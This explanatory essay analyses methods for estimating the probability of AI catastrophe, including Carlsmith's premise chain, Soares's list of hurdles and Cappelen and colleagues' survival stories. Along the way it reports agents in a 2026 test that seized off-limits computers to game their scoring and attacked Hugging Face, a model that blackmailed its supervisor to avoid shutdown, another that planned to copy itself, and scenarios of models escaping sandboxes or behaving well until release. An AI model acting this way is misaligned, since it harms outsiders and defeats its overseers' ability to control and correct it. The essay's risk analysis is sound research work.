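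The institute measures this by a question's "value of information", which depends on how far each possible answer would move a forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 30%, and that otherwise it would fall to 5%. (Weighted by their probabilities, these must average to her current 10%: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.) On average, the answer would move her estimate by 8 percentage points. A more dramatic event might raise her estimate to 50%, but if she gives it only a 1% chance, finding out whether it happens would move her estimate by less than one point on average.

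In another of the institute's studies, researchers interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI, and eight forecasters with superforecaster-level records judged how each answer would affect their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times more informative than the AI questions that attracted the most activity on two forecasting platforms. The group was very small, and the institute calls the evidence initial. But the most popular questions could plausibly be poor guides to extinction, since people may follow them because they are exciting or easy to settle.

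The answer to a question can change both sides' estimates a lot without bringing them closer together. If the first four of Carlsmith's premises came true, his original numbers would imply a 38% chance of catastrophe, up from 5%, and the superforecasters' numbers would imply 2%, up from 0.2%. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of 19. To bring them closer, a question would have to be about recovery, such as whether people managed to find and shut down every copy of a misbehaving system after a smaller accident.

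### Adding the other paths

A single chain gives the probability of one path to catastrophe. To estimate the total, a person can draw a tree whose branches cover every possible future without overlapping. Calling the branches B1, B2 and so on:

P(catastrophe) = P(B1) × P(catastrophe|B1) + P(B2) × P(catastrophe|B2) + …

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives. It defines transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. This suggests a first division into futures with such AI and futures without it. Participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp drew a tree with more levels. They divide the futures in which AI makes catastrophe more likely into those where the danger comes from one dominant system and those where it comes from several. They then divide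 the single-system futures by whether the system has an accurate idea of what could cause a catastrophe, and again by whether it expects its own actions to affect the risk.

Suppose transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving. If it does, there is a 30% chance that one system dominates, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a 70% chance that none does, in which case the risk is 10%. The risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 13%. If there is no risk without transformative AI, the overall risk is 0.8 × 13%, or 10.4%.

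The sum is correct only if each future belongs to exactly one branch. The camp's participants ensure this for one of their divisions by defining a dominant system as one that affects the risk more than all the others combined, so there is either one such system or none. They describe their branches as both independent and mutually exclusive, but branches that each have some chance of happening cannot be both in the usual sense, because if one happens, the other cannot. Their first division, into futures where AI makes catastrophe more likely and futures where it does not, is also hard to use, because even a complete history of the century might not be enough to tell which side it belonged to.

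The entries in a list of causes can overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes four kinds of pathway: misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by people, failures inside organizations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. Suppose a company rushing to beat a rival skips its safety checks and releases a misaligned system, which a terrorist group then uses in an attack. This future fits all four descriptions, so estimating each pathway separately and adding the results would count it four times. One solution is to assign each future to a single pathway by a rule, such as which failure came first. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities and warn against a universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because these matter in different ways on different pathways.

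The effect of a missing branch depends on how the estimate is built. In a list of separate paths to catastrophe, leaving one out can only make the total too low. Growiec and Prettner expect the true risk to be higher than their analysis suggests, because it concentrates on AI takeover and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. In a tree whose branches must add up to 100%, the missing branch's share goes to the other branches, so the total can be too high or too low. Suppose the tree above, which gives a 13% risk if transformative AI arrives, leaves out a kind of future that has a 20% chance. If the risk in that future is 50%, the correct figure is 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 20%. If the risk there is only 1%, the correct figure is about 11%, and the original estimate was too high.

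Unlisted paths matter most to people with low estimates. Carlsmith gives his chain about a 5% chance of completing. If 10% of the remaining futures end in an AI catastrophe by some other path, the total rises to almost 15%. On Soares's estimate, the chain fails in only 23% of futures, so the same 10% adds about two points. For someone who gives the chain 0.2%, almost any reasonable estimate for the other paths will be larger.

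### The early premises in 2026

The first premise looks considerably more likely than it did in 2021. Growiec and Prettner list expected arrival dates for transformative AI that run from 2027 to 2047, including a median of 2032 on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026. All are well before 2070, and they concern AI that can do every economically valuable task, which is harder to build than a system that beats the best humans at some powerful tasks. Aschenbrenner (2024) and Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) are among the sources that give the earliest date, 2027. Aschenbrenner had given APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. These are still forecasts, though, and people who expect an early arrival may be more likely to publish a date.

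The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 is more direct evidence. It fits Carlsmith's description of planning well, since the agents pursued an objective over many steps in an environment that nobody had prepared for them. It is weaker evidence of strategic awareness, because the agents evidently took some account of being scored but did not need any wider understanding of what they could do with power over people. The attack also does not show that the agents were better than the best human hackers.

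The second premise has also held up. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow systems might be used instead of APS systems, but a company that runs more than a thousand agents in one test is clearly not relying on narrow systems alone. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI even where they would rather keep some control, because rivals that hand them over will have lower costs. They think the pressure may be strongest in war, where armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. Some of those military systems are narrow, so their use is better evidence that armies are willing to delegate than that they need APS systems.

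The Hugging Face incident's bearing on the later premises is much less clear. METR's report of August 2026 examined how the agents behaved and why. They needed access to off-limits computers to outwit the test's scoring, and they took it. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence, in that an agent with an ordinary goal took something it was not supposed to have because it was useful. But the agents were in a test of hacking, so they did not have to develop an interest in breaking into computers by themselves. There is also little sign that they wanted to keep what they had gained, or to gain more of it, once the test was over. And if most of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack ran on the same model, they should not be counted as 700 separate pieces of evidence.

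The fourth premise requires deployed systems and a trillion dollars of damage, and the incident involved neither. It could even slightly support Carlsmith's optimism about testing, since one would hope to discover such behaviour in a test. But this test harmed an outside company. His third premise assumes a fairly clear boundary between testing a system and deploying it, and that boundary is less clear for agents that can get out of a test environment.

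Someone who raises the first premise's probability because of recent progress should probably raise the third's as well. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time in which to learn how to make systems safe. If APS systems arrive around 2030, researchers will have had less than ten of those years.

Suppose someone now treats the first two premises as certain and thinks the events of 2026 were twice as likely if the third is true as if it is false. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise rises to 57%, and the superforecasters' 58% rises to 73%. With their other numbers unchanged, his product rises to 14% and theirs to 0.4%. The ratio between the two products grows from about 25 to almost 40, because the superforecasters had already given the early premises high probabilities and had less room to raise them.

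## Success as a list of things that must all go right

Carlsmith's chain lists what has to happen for AI to end in catastrophe, but Nate Soares thinks survival is what requires a long list of things to go right. He gives such a list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes at over 90%. People who saw catastrophe as a narrow target kept asking him how he could be so sure humanity would hit it, and he answers that survival is the narrow target.

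### The sixteen hurdles

Four of the items concern the state of the world. There must be a way to keep the world from being destroyed by using an early AGI that is still weak enough for its makers to align. A leading organization must know of such a strategy and accept it. The organization then needs enough time to build the AGI, align it and use it, which very likely means being several years ahead of everyone else or having only cautious and friendly rivals. Finally, no government must blunder in a way that stops the organization.

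Another five are technical. Alignment researchers have to be central to how companies build AGI. Their work has to be productive, and they have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The work has to be divisible among many people or require few successive steps, or else the researchers need a lot of time. They also have to do much of it without an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying misaligned AGIs until they finish.

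The last seven concern the organizations that build AGI first. Their teams have to care about alignment in the right way, which Soares thinks rules out a team whose only plan is to raise its AGI with kindness. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great social and time pressure. Somebody has to notice the warning signs, and may need a lot of influence to be heard. The team must not leak the technology or split in a way that spreads it. It must also guard its insights before AGI exists, because a bigger lead could give it three years to work on alignment instead of six months.

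For Soares, missing any one item would be fatal mostly because of what he counts as success, though he doesn't argue this item by item. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, he says that humanity needs to use some AI system to end the danger from all the others, and then leave the future in good hands. One aligned system isn't enough. If a rival copies a careful company's design and skips the safety work, the rival's system can still kill everyone. So a leak can be fatal even after the technical work has succeeded, as can a government shutting down the careful company while leaving the careless one running.

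The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Soares works, has made a similar case by counting outcomes. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) names ten difficulties and grants that people could address each one individually, but finds the combination very dark. It also says there are many paths to disaster for every path to a good future. However, the number of paths to an outcome doesn't determine its probability. An airliner can crash in far more ways than it can land safely, yet nearly all flights land safely. But engineers made airliners that safe by studying decades of crashes, and Soares doubts that anyone would get to study many failures of a powerful AI.

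He gives no probabilities for the sixteen items, so his 90% does not come from multiplying them. Mild pessimism about each item would be enough to reach it, though. If the items were independent and each had an 87% chance of going right, all sixteen would go right only about 11% of the time. If each of the three groups is instead treated as a single condition with a 46% chance of going right, the chance that all three go right is just under 10%.

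Soares calls the list a toy model. Some items can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run teams or poor coordination between countries. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes his model as a set of conditions any of which can cause catastrophe, which is stricter than his claim. The list also assumes that humanity has to face the alignment problem. Scientists might first learn to copy a human brain accurately into a fast computer, for example. If humanity has a 4% chance of avoiding the problem in some such way, and half of those futures go well, the chance of survival is at least 2% however long the list is. Soares thinks this floor is low enough to leave his overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe above 90%. That estimate covers misalignment but not misuse.

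The list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A commenter called titotal pointed out under the post that Soares treats this as nearly certain. If there is a 95% chance that something on the list goes wrong, but a rogue AI would then win only 60% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 57%. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. In the board game Go, about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI, which Bensinger calls a strong hint but not a proof. The comparison is limited because a Go program can practise on a perfect copy of the game, and no AI system could rehearse a takeover on a perfect copy of the world.

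### Avoiding a catastrophe and reaching safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks its framing lowers estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe will happen by 2070, but Lifland would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In such a state, the main developers might have agreed to slow down and use safe, limited AI systems to catch dangerous ones while alignment research continues.

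Even a consistent person will answer the two questions differently. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to catastrophe by 2070 and a 50% chance to reaching a safe state by then. In the other 40% of futures, humanity has survived to 2070 but is still in danger. The chance of failure is 10% if those futures count as success and 50% if they count as failure.

Lifland worries partly that the chain leads readers to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity, when safety requires that nobody deploys a system that would. If each of twenty developers independently had a 3% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 46%, even though a reader picturing a typical developer would feel fairly safe. In such cases, a high probability may be correct, but people avoid giving one for fear of seeming overconfident.

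Carlsmith answered that asking about a good future brings in too much, such as the misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one will deploy systems that disempower humanity. That narrower question keeps most of what Lifland wanted without committing anyone to Soares's figure. Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he put AI catastrophe of any kind at about 35 to 40%.

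Soares made a related objection in his review. Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms as a set of ways to survive, any one of which is enough, but Soares wanted a list of things that survival requires. His example list was at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%, though these were not Soares's own numbers. If the same person also accepted Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, there would be a 72.5% chance of neither survival nor catastrophe, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

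Carlsmith thought the argument depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, and that it clearly might not. For instance, humanity has some chance of surviving even with less than 20 years. A full estimate must therefore include the chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing. If that chance is 30%, and survival is certain when all three hold, the total is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%. To reach Carlsmith's 95%, the chance of surviving with a condition missing would have to be 94%. So someone who accepts the 22.5% can agree with Carlsmith only if they think survival is almost as likely without all three conditions as with them.

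### If alignment is only as hard as a steam engine

Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between the first sufficiently capable AGI and the first deployment of a dangerous one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than anything people have done before. Dickens (2026) takes this further in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, which argues that even then humanity would probably not survive. The comparison comes from a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. His colleague Evan Hubinger had written that if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is at or below the steam-engine level, and he doesn't expect people to fail.

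Dickens gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam engines were pumps, which didn't need brakes, and Cugnot built his vehicle without them. He allegedly crashed it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but a similar oversight in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might leave nobody able to correct it.

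In one of Dickens's two scenarios, a developer aligns a model that is nearly powerful enough to kill everyone and then builds a more powerful one. The alignment methods fail on the new model in ways that some tinkering would fix, but nobody does it because the model passes the tests that caught its predecessor's faults. The model then finds a security hole in its isolated environment, persuades someone to let it out, or behaves well until the company releases it. In the other scenario, the developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work, either to beat a competitor or because its chief executive wants power.

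One commenter replied that showing a plan is risky does not show that it will probably fail. The commenter wrote that most people who work on alignment would call the risk of having AI solve alignment unacceptably high, which is a much weaker claim than a chance of failure above 50%. Dickens gives only one number, a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. If they don't carry over, he says only that there is a big risk. If that risk is 80%, extinction is more likely than not only when the methods have less than about a 43% chance of carrying over. If it is 50% or lower, the overall chance of extinction cannot exceed 50%, however unlikely the methods are to carry over.

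Dickens thinks the methods are unlikely to carry over, because people can't predict how something that outthinks them will think. His conclusion could well follow from his assumptions. But as another commenter suggested, Olah probably had in mind a world where something like today's training and testing keeps working all the way to superintelligence. If so, Dickens and Olah disagree about how hard alignment is, and calling it as easy as a steam engine would hide that.

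A third commenter objected that Dickens's argument works only if disastrous new problems are likely at every step from one model to the next. But if ten steps remain, a chance of about 7% at each is enough to make disaster more likely than not. Still, 7% is high for any one step if the last several went well and each new model closely resembles the one before.

"As hard as the steam engine" could also mean that alignment takes the same total effort. Cugnot's vehicle came 71 years after Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), which tries to calibrate Olah's scale, asks whether researchers will finish in time and answers "Very likely not". On this reading, people could overlook nothing essential and still fail at a problem of ordinary difficulty because they started too late.

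### Required, beyond repair, and unrelated to the rest

A hurdle's full difficulty counts against the chance of success only if humanity must clear it, can't repair a failure later, and clearing it doesn't make the other hurdles easier. Soares's hurdles differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

Some of these conditions apply to only one kind of plan. A leading organization needs a strategy for using an early AGI only if the plan relies on an AGI to end the danger. If the major governments agreed not to build one and enforced the agreement, nobody would need that strategy, though competent governments would matter even more. The condition on how research builds up already contains three alternatives. Secrecy matters mainly because it preserves a lead, so it is less important if rivals are careful too. Time is much harder to do without, and so is alignment for anyone who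 does build AGI. If alignment took almost no extra effort, as Carlsmith thinks possible, most of the technical hurdles would go away.

Other failures are serious but reversible if people act before a dangerous system is loose. A company can replace a careless team, outside reviewers can expose a fake solution, and a government can repeal a bad law. But nobody can undo a leak once a rival has learned the design.

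The biggest disagreement is over whether people could recover from deploying a misaligned system. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that a new model won't gain a decisive advantage over everyone else because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed smoothly from earlier ones. If he is right, researchers don't have to foresee every lethal problem. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens warns against deciding that alignment has to be solvable by trial and error because the alternative is too hard. Garriga-Alonso doesn't reason this way, but his argument depends on a trend that could change.

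Soares expects few chances to learn from failures, because he thinks few AI systems will do the enormous damage needed to serve as a warning without killing everyone. He also expects people to waste such a warning. He predicted that COVID-19, a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, would not lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but again pointed to the backlash against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thinks it very unlikely that an AI would do that much harm and no more.

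The Hugging Face attack was a failure that people survived and could study, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. It is only weak evidence against the view of Soares, who worries about systems far more capable than the agents that carried out the attack.

Clearing one hurdle can also help with others. A company with a long lead has more time for research and less reason to ignore warnings, and a team that cares about alignment will probably guard its designs better. The largest effect could come from AI systems that help with alignment. If fifty people could solve the problem in fifty years, fifty AI systems of equal skill working 1,200 times as fast would need about two weeks. But people would have to check fifty years of work in two weeks or trust it unchecked. Dickens similarly complains that the more of the work developers hand to AI, the harder it becomes to tell whether the plan is succeeding.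 Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. A company that keeps its insights secret, for example, hides them from outsiders who might notice that its solution only appears to work.

Small changes in these judgements can add up to a very large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the sixteen hurdles has an 80% chance of going right, independently of the others. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

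| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All sixteen are required, and no failure is repairable | 3% |
| Only twelve are required | 7% |
| People repair half of all failures, so each hurdle goes right 90% of the time | 28% |
| Clearing the first hurdle raises the chance at each of the others to 97% | 64% |

These changes all raise the estimated chance of survival, but a list can also leave out hurdles, which makes the estimate too high. Adding eight missing hurdles, each with a 97% chance of being cleared, would lower the last figure to 50%.

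### A medium chance of success

Anyone can also work backwards from an overall chance of success to what it implies about the parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and others had claimed that MIRI had a medium probability of success. More than a decade ago, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked, in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, what that estimate was based on and what counted as success.

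The main answer, from someone at MIRI, started from how few others seemed to be working on the problem. That is a reason to think MIRI will deserve much of the credit if humanity succeeds, but not that humanity will succeed, and if anything it suggests the opposite. For example, if humanity has a 10% chance of building safe AI, and MIRI's work has a 50% chance of making the difference if it does, MIRI's chance of success is 5%. The person from MIRI also allowed that others might pick up its work after the organization was gone. One participant objected that this didn't bring the chance close to medium, because somebody using MIRI's work would still have to solve an extremely hard problem before anyone else made a fatal mistake.

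The matter is hard to settle from Soares's list. If "medium" means a 30% chance of overall success, each of sixteen independent hurdles would need about a 93% chance of going right. For a 10% chance of success, each would need about 87%, and for 3%, about 80%. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance that a company's managers will recognize a fake solution is closest to 93%, 87% or 80%.

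MIRI's *The Problem* says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods or understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. This sounds much more pessimistic than MIRI's earlier statement, but a 30% chance of success would fit both.

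## Survival by any one of several routes

Humanity must clear all sixteen of Soares's hurdles to survive. Another approach is to list ways of surviving, any one of which would be enough, and estimate how likely they are to all fail. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) do this in *AI Survival Stories* for four broad ways, which they call survival stories. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

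They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. A world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people fairly free counts as survival. Carlsmith would probably call the same world a catastrophe, so his 5% and the figures below cover different outcomes and different periods.

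### The four stories

In the first story, a technical plateau, extremely powerful AI is too hard to build. The main challenge to this story is AI's recent progress and the talent and money that companies devote to it. AI might also be dangerous without surpassing people, because millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be enough. Some sceptics expect language models to run out of human-written training data or never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

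In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. But each country or company stands to gain from better AI while everyone shares the risk, and if one stops alone, its rivals will carry on. A serious accident might bring governments together, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. The accident would have to be clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to blame on something engineers could easily fix. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face meets the first condition better than the second, since people can blame a badly isolated test. Even many deaths may not be enough, since governments still allow cars, which kill over a million people a year.

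Alignment, the third story, requires only that powerful AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity. They could be indifferent to people and spend their time on obscure mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen, because companies want AI workers that help them against their competitors, and because AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control. If an indifferent system left Earth, the companies would go back to trying to build one that stayed.

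The last story is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI system that aims to destroy them. This would have to work almost perfectly, yet every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human inspector or a shutdown switch. People also disagree about how much the difficulty of building AI systems that can be switched off adds to the danger. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the leading arguments that this will be hard, and finds that each needs substantial further assumptions to support fears of an existential catastrophe.

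### What the four probabilities imply

Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity flips the second, and so on, and four tails mean destruction. By the chain rule:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and no alignment)

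The table gives their five examples, with each story's chance of success if the ones before it fail. Because of this condition, nobody has to decide whether a ban on something impossible would count as a technical or a cultural plateau.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
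| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

These results are correct, but the text around them contains two mistakes. A sixth character, the hesitant pessimist, gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, and Cappelen and colleagues put the resulting P(doom) at roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right, since 0.95⁴ is 0.81, but the lower one should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. A P(doom) of 24% would require a 30% chance for each story. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is actually the ratio between their chances of destruction, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, a ratio of about 2.9.

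Both errors appear in the preprint and in the version published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. In both versions, the caption of the original table also mistakenly gives P(doom) as the product of the stories' chances of success, which would make it 65.61% for the strong optimist and 0.01% for the pessimist.

The separate columns are useful because they show where the two fans disagree. The alignment fan gives extremely powerful AI a 72% chance of arriving (0.9 × 0.8), and the cultural plateau fan gives it 66.5%. They differ much more on the chance of destruction if it does arrive, which the alignment fan puts at 30% and the cultural plateau fan at 72%. The cultural plateau fan therefore has the higher P(doom) despite having more faith in a ban, mostly because of views unrelated to bans.

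Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance can keep P(doom) to 5% only by giving at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if the plateaus fail. They call this quite a strong attitude, but it requires only a 50% chance for alignment and a 50% chance for oversight if alignment fails. Giving each of the four stories 53% already puts P(doom) below 5%, and giving each 58% brings it down to about 3%. Reaching 0.1% would take about 82% for each. The argument is therefore much stronger against people who consider the danger negligible than against someone who puts it at 3%.

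The stories can also interfere with each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents can thus make a ban less likely, though on the alignment fan's numbers this effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefit. If the technology raises the chance that oversight works from 40% to 50%, P(doom) falls unless the chance of a ban also drops from 20% to below 4%.

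### Small risks over thousands of years

The case against oversight depends heavily on how long oversight has to last. Over thousands of years, people would have to watch many different AI systems in many places, with a small chance of disaster each time. Unless these chances are perfectly correlated, they accumulate. The systems would also become more powerful, and existing methods of control might stop working. The table shows how a constant yearly risk accumulates, leaving out any increase in risk as the systems become more powerful.

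| Yearly chance that oversight fails fatally | Over 50 years | Over 300 years | Over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | almost 100% |

By this standard, the examples make favorable assumptions about oversight. Even the pessimist's 10% chance of success over 3,000 years implies a yearly risk of failure below 0.08%.

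People could use AI to improve their safety methods, and the yearly risk might then fall fast enough for the total risk to stay small. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety methods will not keep pace with the dangers. Each time AI systems gain a new ability, there may be a period in which nobody knows how to control it. Developers will also keep making safe systems more powerful, because accepting slightly less control could make a system much more powerful.

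This reply works only if the dangerous periods keep coming. Suppose one comes every century and carries a 2% risk of destruction. After 3,000 years, the cumulative risk is 45%. If AI reaches its physical limits after five centuries and the dangerous periods then stop, the total is just under 10%. Developers' ambition is a good reason to expect them to keep seeking more power, but it doesn't show that there will always be more to find.

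The risks must also be at least partly independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a method of oversight has a flaw that would kill everyone within a century, and that without this flaw the method is perfectly sound. The risk is then 30% over one century and still 30% over thirty centuries.

P(doom) can depend heavily on the time horizon. The alignment fan, for example, gives a 36% chance that everything before oversight fails. If oversight has a yearly risk of 0.1%, P(doom) is 1.8% over 50 years and 34% over 3,000. The 50-year figure should be lower still, because the plateaus are also more likely to last for decades than for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues point out that learning from an accident has never led people to hold back a technology for a thousand years, but a ban that lasted until 2076 would be much less remarkable. Someone who gives each story 50% over thousands of years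 might give each 70% over the next fifty, and that change alone would lower P(doom) from 6.25% to 0.8%.

Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods. This seems right for the race between companies and the doubts about alignment, since a powerful system with dangerous goals might not wait centuries to act. It is much less true of oversight. Estimating P(doom) for this century therefore requires new numbers for all four stories.

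### Conflict without destruction

Alignment has the most direct defence. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc accepts that AI systems may have goals that conflict with human ones, but asks why the conflict should end in humanity's destruction. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict. Anyone arguing that they will destroy humanity would have to explain how, for instance by discussing nuclear weapons and who controls them. Svarc finds no such explanation in the case against alignment.

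He makes a similar objection to the claim that instrumental convergence will lead AI systems to seek power. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always worth what he would have to give up for it. Instrumental convergence threatens alignment only if, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is an AI system's best way of achieving them even when doing so destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't defend that stronger claim. Thorstad makes much the same criticism of the argument for power-seeking in Carlsmith's report.

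Svarc also finds their evidence about current training methods thin. They doubt reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the preferred ones. But half the examples in the list of alignment failures they cite are older than the technique, and one example in another of their sources is a model that asks an unnecessary question before doing a simple sum. Svarc adds that companies under pressure to make AI useful have an even stronger reason to make AI that doesn't want to destroy humanity.

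In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they meant only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. States deter each other because their powers are comparable, and people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful system. As newer evidence, Cappelen and colleagues describe a model that planned to copy itself over a competitor and another that tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests are a fairly good answer to the complaint about old examples, but they don't supply the missing mechanism, because a model that blackmails one person is still far from having the ability, or the goal, to destroy everyone.

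If Svarc persuades everyone in the table to give alignment a 90% chance, P(doom) falls to 1.25% for the moderate optimist and 4.3% for the alignment fan. The pessimist is still left with 7.3% because they give each of the other three stories only a 10% chance.

### An upper limit and a lower limit

There may also be ways to survive that are not on the list. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives an example with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control. The others would stop any system that tried to take over, so none destroys humanity. Similar reasons may explain why no human being has destroyed humanity, since nobody can do it alone and large groups who want to are hard to organize. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such a stalemate as an extreme case of oversight. But people in Dung's example don't detect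 or disable anything, so the argument about fallible inspectors and switches doesn't directly apply.

Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would make the list complete, but Dung thinks it would not improve the estimate, because nobody can judge how likely a collection of unknown futures is. Broadening the definition of oversight doesn't help either if the person estimating the probability of oversight never thought about stalemates.

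He concludes that survival stories give an upper limit on P(doom), since including any omitted story would lower the estimate. A chain of premises such as Carlsmith's gives a lower limit, because it leaves out other paths to disaster. He recommends using both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Adding a missing survival story lowers every estimate by the same proportion. If there is a 20% chance that something unlisted saves humanity when all four stories fail, the pessimist's P(doom) falls from 66% to 52% and the moderate optimist's from 6.25% to 5%. The unlisted stories would need a 50% chance of saving humanity to halve the estimates.

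Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper limit, but they don't expect the overestimate to be large. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. If he doesn't come, it will probably be for one of those reasons, though he could have another. The comparison assumes that the listed routes to survival cover most of the probability, which Dung doubts. People know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has ever seen a species survive extremely powerful AI.

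They are willing to add a world of many AI systems as a fifth story. In their simplest model, some of the systems are aligned and bargain for a proportionate share of the world's resources, so humanity gets some of those resources. They list several ways this could go wrong, including war between the systems and aligned systems being weaker than the rest. But this case is easier than the hardest version of Dung's, in which no system is on humanity's side and people survive only because none can win.

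Recovery could be another survival story missing from the list. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilization-scale catastrophe need not be permanent if enough people, knowledge and institutions survive. If an AI system killed most of humanity and then broke down, and the survivors rebuilt within three centuries, all four stories would have failed, but humanity would not have been destroyed by the definition Cappelen and colleagues use.

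A list of disasters can also be made complete. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. These categories cover every such future, but the last could contain accidents that nobody has imagined. Someone who estimated all five probabilities and combined them could therefore still get too low a total, for the same reason that including "anything else" didn't help with survival.

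### Limits made from guesses

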